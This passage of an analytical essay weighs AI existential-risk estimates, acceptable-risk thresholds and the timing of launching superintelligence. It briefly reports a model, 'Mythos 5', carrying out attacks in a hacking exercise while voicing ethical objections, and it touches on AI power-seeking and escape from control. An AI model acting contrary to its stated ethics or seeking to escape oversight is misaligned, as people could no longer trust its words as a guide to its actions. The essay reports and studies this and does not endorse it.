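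The bias can also make safety work look better than it is. Companies may neglect safety because they are in a race, and a race could be dangerous in other ways, for instance by making war between rival countries more likely. The risk without safety work would then include dangers that safety work could not have removed.

A question about the effect of safety work should ask people to imagine changing only the amount of that work. Bensinger did this by describing a world that was otherwise as similar as possible. One respondent objected that a world with such an enormous research effort would surely also have far more effort going into governing AI, and was unsure how to allow for this. The biorisk study has a similar problem. A world in which AI suddenly matches top virologists probably also has better AI in other fields, and a world whose governments require DNA screening may have had a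 frightening outbreak first.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that conditional forecasts by AI models could help people study how policies affect catastrophic risk. These forecasts require the same caution, because a model asked to assume a strict new law may infer that something alarming led to it.

### Warnings that prevent disasters

A warning can reduce the risk it describes. Suppose a researcher believes that a technology carries a 40% risk without safety work and a 2% risk with it, and sees only a 25% chance that anyone will do the work. The overall risk is then 30.5%. The researcher publishes this figure, governments respond, and the chance of adequate safety work rises to 95%, which lowers the overall risk to 3.9%. If no disaster follows, the warning could be the reason, though critics may say that the researcher was wrong to be so worried.

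If no disaster happens, how much that counts against the researcher depends on whether people did the safety work. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1% with or without the work. If people did the work, the researcher gave a 98% chance of no disaster and the skeptic 99%, so the outcome hardly favors either. If nobody did the work, the researcher gave only a 60% chance of no disaster, so the outcome favors the skeptic by a ratio of 99 to 60, though it doesn't refute the researcher.

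The same reasoning applies to mirror life. If scientists heed the warning and never make a mirror bacterium, the absence of an epidemic will not be evidence of how dangerous the bacterium would have been.

Forecasters could try to allow for how people will respond to their estimates. Suppose the risk is again 2% with safety work and 40% without it, the chance of safety work is 50% if nobody publishes an estimate, and each percentage point in a published estimate raises that chance by one point. The risk is 21% if nothing is published, but publishing "21%" would lower it to about 13%. Publishing "15%" would lower it to about 15%, so only that estimate would still be accurate after people had read it. In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will respond, and a high estimate could increase the danger by convincing rivals that the technology is powerful enough to race for. It is more practical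 to publish both conditional risks, which do not change just because safety work becomes more likely.

Excusing failed predictions this way is dangerous because anyone who predicts a disaster can later take credit for preventing it. Forecasters can guard against this by stating in advance what they expect to happen if people do not take precautions, preferably something that researchers can test safely. In the laboratory trial, researchers tested such a prediction on a small scale by giving beginners models without some of their usual safeguards. The results showed that the forecasters who had expected a large effect were wrong, without anyone having to wait for an epidemic.

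## Whether such numbers mean anything

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known argument that governments should ignore every estimate of the danger from AI. Someone can hold this view and still accept that AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, do not object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately. They hold governments to a higher standard because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they could not sensibly reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction, the people who rely on those models could ask how the 10% was estimated.

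### No precedents, no theory and no record to check

An estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction could come from past cases, a theory or someone's judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor find all three inadequate. A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the result by 20%. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

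A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever ended a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust a large one would throw up. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found no quantitative models, only the kind of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

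Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show skill at judging very small risks, even though an excellent record might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who gives no explanation. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, that forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high. Yet under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one was 95% certain to come out ahead.

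The figure of a trillion is misleading, because in this example the two forecasters answer different questions and few of the events are rare. A tournament that asked only about rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, they are probably overestimating the chances. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right on the narrower point that a tournament cannot show whether someone who judges rare floods and bank failures well would also judge human extinction well.

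Some critics suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to AI safety. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to choose the upper end of their range. However, a figure near the top of the range isn't necessarily an exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks that 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right should report their average, about 0.5%, as their honest probability.

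### Why refusing to estimate is not neutral

Forecasters reply that people often predict unusual events and sometimes do it well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. It invaded 13 days later. This is good evidence that forecasts can be useful without a close precedent, although wars between neighbors have far more precedents than human extinction does.

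A more powerful reply is that a government cannot avoid the question by declining to put a number on it. Suppose a country of 40 million people values each life at $5 million and ignores foreigners and future generations. Extinction would then cost it $200 trillion. It is considering two measures, and each is worth its price if

risk × share of the risk removed × $200 trillion > cost

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
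|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of AI systems | $2 billion | One tenth | 0.01% |
| Joining an international halt to AI development | $6 trillion | Half | 6% |

All these figures are invented, but any real choice has the same structure. Testing is worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so the government can pay for it without agreeing on the number. The halt is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%. By joining or refusing, a government acts as if the risk were above or below 6%, even if nobody there has written down a probability. Refusing is not automatically the cautious choice, because it forgoes a net gain of $4 trillion if the risk is really 10%, while joining wastes $5 trillion if the risk is 1%.

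Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Testing might be one such policy. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they expect these to increase existential risk. If they are right, the halt would not reduce the risk and would be a bad idea at any probability. But one reader of their essay objected that someone who finds the risk impossible to estimate should also be unsure whether restrictions would raise it. The same reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a respectable view about who should bear the harm from a mistake, but people who would be killed by the mistake may not share it.

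Some decisions depend more on how much a measure would change the risk than on how large the risk is. Gowers is very uncertain about extinction from AI, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. He reasons that if they lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This argument doesn't require choosing between 1% and 10%, but a reduction of 0.1 points is no easier to verify than the original risk.

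### Auditing a single figure

Critics can also look for the evidence behind a particular estimate. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, does this for two of Ord's figures, a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century and a 1 in 10,000 chance from natural ones. The post is part of a long series in which Thorstad, a philosopher, also examines estimates for climate change and AI.

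Thorstad argues that Ord's evidence on natural pandemics mostly supports a figure lower than Ord's 1 in 10,000. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and researchers have confirmed only one case of a disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord adds that modern travel and modern medicine have changed the risk in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. Thorstad doesn't see how this supports Ord's estimate, and doubts that anyone expects even one existential catastrophe from 10,000 repeats of Covid-19. A reader replied that one should instead imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infected.

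For engineered pandemics, Ord points to laboratory accidents, the Soviet biological weapons program and the growing number of people who can modify viruses. Thorstad replies that the US government commissioned a thousand-page report on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the worst outcome it modeled was 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. The Soviet program employed 9,000 scientists, but according to one expert it never produced a weapon that would have changed the result of a battle.

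The audit shows that Ord's book does not establish a risk of 1 in 30, but it does not show that the risk is lower. Another reader noted that nobody can have data on what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. Specialists also have good reason not to publish workable plans for a pandemic, but this leaves outsiders unable to check the claim. Thorstad's alternative needs a defense too. He starts from the fact that most events have a tiny chance of ending humanity, perhaps one in ten billion or less, and asks for strong arguments before raising that estimate. But most events are a poor comparison for pandemics, because pandemics have killed a larger share of humanity than almost anything else.

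*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) applies the same standard to AI. The argument that AI systems would seek power holds only if they would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad says its defenders mostly show that power would be useful. Money is useful to almost everyone, but few people would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. He expects advanced systems to have similar scruples, and reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

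Events since that exchange have weakened this evidence. Mythos 5 carried out attacks in the recreated hacking exercise despite its own answers about the harm, which shows that a model's good answers about ethics are a poor guide to its behavior. Thorstad's main demand, that policy on this scale have a correspondingly strong argument, is still reasonable. How strong the argument must be depends on the policy. A disputed argument that raises the estimated risk to 0.1% is enough to justify the testing in the example, but someone who wants the halt has to defend a figure above 6%.

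### Estimates billions of times apart

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal asks why sincere estimates of the same risk differ so much. In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Even plentiful data may not make such an estimate reliable. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that attacks became rarer in a regular pattern as death tolls rose. titotal extended this pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. That figure is too unreliable to take seriously, because the death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten and the extension adds seven more. The exponent that describes how quickly attacks become rarer also varied between 1.5 and 3 over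 the years. Over seven powers of ten, the difference between those two exponents changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Estimates of ordinary quantities have natural limits. Someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population still knows that it is between ten thousand and a few billion. But a probability can be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so a bad guess can be wrong by almost any factor.

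Trying to be modest can also produce a bad estimate. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of an enormous eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If a respected researcher gives 5% for some new danger, others may repeat it until it seems like the moderate position. The forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises a similar concern, that people could anchor on Ord's figures.

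titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The best answer is that a decision rarely depends on the whole range. In the example with two measures, someone who believes 1 in 100 billion and someone who believes one in a million would both reject testing and the halt, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. Someone at 10% and someone at 50% would accept both measures. All that matters is whether the risk is above 0.01% and whether it is above 6%, and arguments may be able to settle that much. Ed's habit is still dangerous here, because a person who says 5% about every unfamiliar danger would pay for protection against all of them.

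### Who sets the terms

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of the field's own research centers, question whose values and intuitions the estimates reflect. They describe a dominant "techno-utopian approach" that combines the beliefs that technology should carry people beyond their biological limits, that the best future is the one with the most total happiness, and that effects on the far future often matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers judged actions mainly by their consequences, and only some of those would want to maximize total happiness.

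A few very rich donors pay for much of the work. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million to projects on potential risks from AI. In an updated version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are increasing the danger.

People's values affect what they count as an existential risk. Bostrom's definition, for example, includes permanent stagnation even in a fair and sustainable society. Values may also affect which remedies people consider. Ord ranks AI as the greatest danger of the century, but Cremer and Kemp object that he recommends safety research instead of delaying or stopping AI. They also think a figure such as one in six makes personal intuitions look like science.

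Cremer and Kemp are most persuasive about calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future. Bostrom once assumed a 1% chance that 10^54 people could come to exist, and concluded that a minuscule reduction in existential risk would be worth more than saving a billion lives. By that reasoning, almost any imaginary danger could justify spending the whole budget on preventing it. They suggest a plausibility threshold, which would require a danger to fit what people already know before anyone calculates its expected harm.

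But extinction is bad by nearly everyone's values, as Cremer and Kemp accept when they recommend studying it separately from debates about the ideal future. Whether AI will kill everyone does not depend on whether anyone wants to colonize space. The example of the two measures counted only 40 million living people, and 10% was still enough to justify the halt. The estimates are not negligible outside the small group either, since the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad. Belonging to the group does seem to raise people's estimates, which is a good reason to recruit forecasters more widely. Cremer and Kemp's case for public deliberation is strongest on the other inputs to the decision, such as how much prosperity people would give up for safety, because expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to answer that for everyone else.

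### Borrowed authority

After Hubinger publicly estimated the risk at more than 10%, several critics attacked the idea of giving any number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a probability from the head of a research team implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold wants researchers to explain the dangers without giving a number.

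*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) advised readers to treat the warnings with skepticism. According to *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), risk analysts normally multiply the probability of a hazard by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and "AI" is too vague to be the hazard in such a calculation.

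Some people in the AI safety community concede part of this. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits it was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure, because people expect an expert's number to come from an established procedure.

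Removing the number from a warning makes it less informative, though the critics are right about how a bare number sounds. "AI could kill all humans" is true even if the chance is one in a billion. A researcher who says "more than 10%, in my personal judgment, for these reasons" gives the public more to argue with and claims less authority. Even precise figures don't guarantee understanding. Shendruk's article at one point gives the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger's post referred to the next decade. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

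In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what people are trying to achieve when they exchange these estimates. Predictions can be small talk, a bid for attention or a way to build a reputation. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson became well known by advertising the forecasts that came true. A prediction can even keep the forecaster alive. In one story, King Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king.

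Harford accepts that some forecasts help people decide what to do, but doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI. He also worries that the subject distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. His test is useful for any estimate. If nobody can name a decision that would change when 1% becomes 10%, the number has no practical use. The halt in the example is such a decision, so exchanging estimates is not entirely idle.

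### Ranges, scenarios and smaller disasters

Someone who finds 4% no more reasonable than 3% or 7% can use an imprecise probability instead of a single figure. This is a set of credences, such as everything from 1% to 10%. Every figure in that range supports testing, so the government can go ahead with it. The halt is justified only if the probability is above 6%, and the range includes figures on both sides of that threshold, so the government needs a further rule to decide.

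A cautious rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Without the halt, the expected loss is at most 10% of $200 trillion, or $20 trillion. With it, the government pays $6 trillion and faces half the risk, for a total of at most $16 trillion, so it should join under this rule. It should stay out under a rule that requires every figure in the range to support a change before making one. The range doesn't settle whether to act on 1% or on 10%, but it shows that the remaining disagreement is about caution. It also depends on the same judgments as a single number does, because somebody has to choose its endpoints. If it ran from 0.001% to 50%, even testing would be in doubt.

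Rowe and Beard, who study how researchers assess existential risk, propose attaching a measure of confidence to each probability and ranking the methods used to produce these estimates. This would help officials distinguish a 10% based on repeated observations from a 10% based on one person's intuition, but they would still have to work out how much less to spend on the second risk.

Instead of using numbers, planners can also write scenarios, detailed accounts of different ways things could go. Harford takes an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios. A large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but had not thought hard about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have led the company to build the wrong machines.

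A government could do the same for AI. In one scenario, a few companies with enormous data centers lead the field, and inspectors could enforce a halt. In another, thousands of groups can train dangerous systems on inexpensive equipment, and a halt would fail whether the risk was 1% or 10%. Comparing the two might show that the most urgent step is to make a halt enforceable, which costs far less than halting. But scenarios don't come with probabilities, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever is easiest to picture. A government that spends more on one scenario than on another is already giving them different weights, and it would do better to write those weights down.

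A third approach is to forecast smaller harms that people can observe. AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, also covers disasters that cost as little as a billion pounds or kill as few as a thousand people. Harford thinks that people might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the definitions are meaningful. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as passing graduate exams in three subjects, which is weak evidence of what AI will do to society.

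Suppose the government finds the 1% and 10% views equally credible. Its average estimate is 5.5%, just too low to justify the halt. People who hold the 1% view think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a disaster with a thousand deaths by 2030, while people who hold the 10% view think the chance is 30%. If the disaster happens, the 10% view becomes six times as credible as the other, the average rises to 8.7%, and the government should join the halt. If it doesn't happen, the average falls to 4.8%.

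The government could announce this trigger in advance, which would give both sides a prediction to defend. But the link between small and large disasters is itself a guess. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with forecasters' views of the long-run risk. AI might also cause many minor accidents without ever threatening humanity, or it might cause no serious accident before an existential one. Someone who expects the second case can't use a trigger and has to choose between 1% and 10% based on the arguments.

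## How much existential risk would be acceptable

Proposals for how much existential risk a government should accept from AI differ widely, mostly because their calculations leave out different things. An analogy with nuclear power gives a limit of one in 100 million a year or lower. Under one calculation of what people now alive stand to gain, launching superintelligence would be worthwhile even at a 96% risk of extinction.

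### Limits borrowed from other industries

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if one in ten million is an acceptable yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He would require developers to show that the risk of losing control was below the limit before they released a system. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

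Russell's starting point is debatable. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's figure for a meltdown as one in a million, and the American limit for core damage is even more lenient. But Russell makes the limit for extinction at most 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. His result, one in 100 million a year, is about the same as Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets.

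Rules about risk to individuals lead to a more lenient limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that many regulators limit each person's yearly risk of death to one in a million. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk of extinction, and the same rule would limit the yearly risk of extinction to one in a million. This treats a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as no worse than an activity that kills 8,000 people worldwide every year.

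Many regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, but they disagree about how strict to be. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Nobody designed these rules for extinction, but the arithmetic is simple. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, one in a million for 1,000 deaths becomes one in 8 trillion for 8 billion deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls faster. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the highest acceptable yearly probability is

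1/(100,000 × N²)

For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion. For 8 billion deaths, N is 800 million and the limit is about 1 in 6 × 10^22.

A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year. It exceeds all of these limits:

| Basis | Highest acceptable risk per year | How many times higher 1% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| Common limit on one person's risk | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
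| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 million to 10 million |
| In proportion to deaths | 1 in 8 trillion | 80 billion |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^20 |

Russell himself says AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a risk of 10% spread over a century.

The last two limits are too strict to be useful because nobody could show that a technology meets them, given the chance that the argument for its safety is flawed. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be ten times the most lenient limit.

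A target also has to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each created a risk of one in a million, the total would be about one in 100,000. American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches by replacing separate limits on the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit on the total risk.

### The Compton constant and risk thresholds

A limit on risk is useful only if there is an estimate to compare it with. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT want AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark says it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will to adopt global safety rules.

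Tegmark reported a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The Guardian describes this as the result of calculations akin to Compton's, but gives no data or derivation. The comparison with Trinity overstates the estimate's reliability, because nobody can model a superintelligence's behavior as well as physicists could model burning air. The 90% must therefore depend heavily on assumptions about how well people could supervise such a system, and someone with different assumptions could calculate 5%. Both figures would exceed every limit in the table, so companies could tell that they had missed the target without agreeing on the constant.

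Koessler and colleagues make the most careful case for safety targets in AI, which they call risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot wait to see its risk estimate before deciding what is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also help it divide its safety budget sensibly between protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A limit on risk lets developers look for the cheapest way to meet it, whereas a rule that requires particular precautions may soon be out of date.

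One argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. To guard against this when estimating the risk of a biological attack, for example, a company could ask a different assessor about each step toward the attack, so that no assessor controls the overall estimate. Applying a threshold also requires deciding how much of the risk to attribute to each company. If each company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already doing, all of them can be reckless and still report low estimates.

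Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They would mainly help set capability thresholds. Suppose the limit is an added risk of one in 100,000 a year that someone causes an engineered pandemic, and ten groups try every year. A model then needs stronger safeguards once it raises each group's chance of success by one in a million. Exceeding a risk threshold could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto a release.

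If thresholds only inform decisions, a developer that cannot estimate the risk has a reason to give them less weight. This is sensible for ordinary risks, but for extinction it gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. Under Russell's rule, the same developer has failed to show that its system is safe enough and may not proceed. Koessler and colleagues do recommend a larger margin of safety for severe and irreversible harm, and extinction is the clearest case.

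They also think that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits. Some executives might welcome this. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that any who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and be ousted by investors.

Limits from other industries also barely reflect AI's potential benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits.

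### Prosperity against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to weigh higher consumption against the risk of extinction. Each year that people run AI raises everyone's consumption (the goods and services they use) by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it to show how people's preferences determine how much risk is acceptable.

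Let g be the yearly growth, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

With these figures, people should stop when v reaches 10. In the United States, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

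If curvature is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people each time their consumption doubles. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% total risk of extinction. If curvature is 2, an extra dollar loses three-quarters of its value with each doubling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% total risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not run AI at all in either case.

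The difference is so large because well-being has an upper limit when curvature is above 1. With a curvature of 2, and death counted as zero, life today is worth 6 units and life with infinite wealth is worth 7, so even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk of death.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt AI. These are the highest risks worth taking:

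| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Economists commonly estimate that curvature is above 1, so the lower two rows are more realistic. In those rows, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does, because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit that doesn't apply to extra years of life. Someone who expects AI to make people rich should therefore accept a risk of a few percent at most, while someone who expects it to double their lifespan might accept a risk of more than 25%.

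These figures are upper limits on acceptable risk if the only options are using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends the model, adds this option, and according to its author's corrected code, pausing is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree.

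Even an acceptable risk can be worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

### The deaths that delay would cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case for accepting a high risk. It compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes.

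His simplest calculation counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, and people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

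But the 97% applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom therefore also asks how long people should wait if safety work keeps lowering the risk. These are some of the best delays in his basic model:

| Risk today | Risk never falls | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
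| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | None | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

The percentages in the column headings are relative, so a risk of 20% that falls by 10% is 18% a year later. In this model, people should launch once the risk falls below

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the result is 19%. The option of waiting therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%.

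Even 19% is probably too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. That would be about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are far from death, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.85%, slightly above today's to allow for aging, the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. Someone facing a 20% risk should then wait about ten years instead of eight months.

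Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once developers have the finished system and can study it directly. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits the fast development better than the pause. But fast development is dangerous if the pause never comes, and competition makes a pause hard to count on.

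Pauses can also carry risks. Bostrom warns that a ban could push the work into military programs or less cooperative countries, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. He prefers a pause by a developer with a lead over its rivals, though he notes that such leads are now only a few months. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has since called for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of AI development.

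### Consent and future people

A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked most of humanity about superintelligence. Russell's comparison with Russian roulette reflects this lack of consent better, because the people holding the gun are pointing it at everyone else. Consent is one of the standards Koessler and colleagues list for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The acceptable risk would also differ from person to person. If success added 20 years to anyone's life, an 80-year-old who expects nine more years would gain from the launch at any risk below 69%, while a 20-year-old who expects 55 more years would gain only if the risk were below 27%. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, favors an earlier launch.

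No policy could have everyone's consent, and a ban would also lead to the deaths of patients who would have accepted the risk. That is a good reason for public institutions, rather than a few companies, to make the decision.

Bostrom does not present his conclusion as the right policy all things considered, and he deliberately leaves out people who do not exist yet. An example shows how much this omission matters. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, 60 million die each year, and a successful launch would end nearly all deaths. Humanity can launch now with a 10% risk of extinction, or wait 20 years for safety work to lower the risk to 2%. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will be born.

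| Expected losses | Launch now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Present people who die while waiting | 0 | 1.2 billion |
| Present people killed by AI | 0.8 billion | 0.14 billion |
| All present people lost | 0.8 billion | 1.34 billion |
| Future people who never live | 10 billion | 2 billion |
| Total | 10.8 billion | 3.34 billion |

Launching at once is better for people now alive, but waiting is much better if future people count equally. Waiting becomes the better choice once the future contains about 7 billion people, roughly the number who will be born in the next 50 years at the current rate. This conclusion doesn't require assuming trillions of descendants, but it does require regarding a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers deny.

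Waiting is also risky, because a war or a pandemic could end humanity first. In this example, launching now would be better for the long-term future only if the other existential risks over the 20 years exceeded about 8%. Ord's estimates for risks other than AI imply about 1.5% over the same period.

Concern for future generations can justify taking more risk. When Jones gives them more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because those generations would live longer too. But this calculation again assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If people can wait, most future generations get the longer lives anyway, and launching early mainly benefits people who would otherwise die during the delay.

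Private incentives are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. If safety research lowers the risk, these actors may launch sooner.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that counting all future people would let a government justify almost any sacrifice by its present citizens. They argue that democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Voters might still accept a compromise that counts their children and grandchildren but not every possible descendant, which would be enough to justify the wait in the example.
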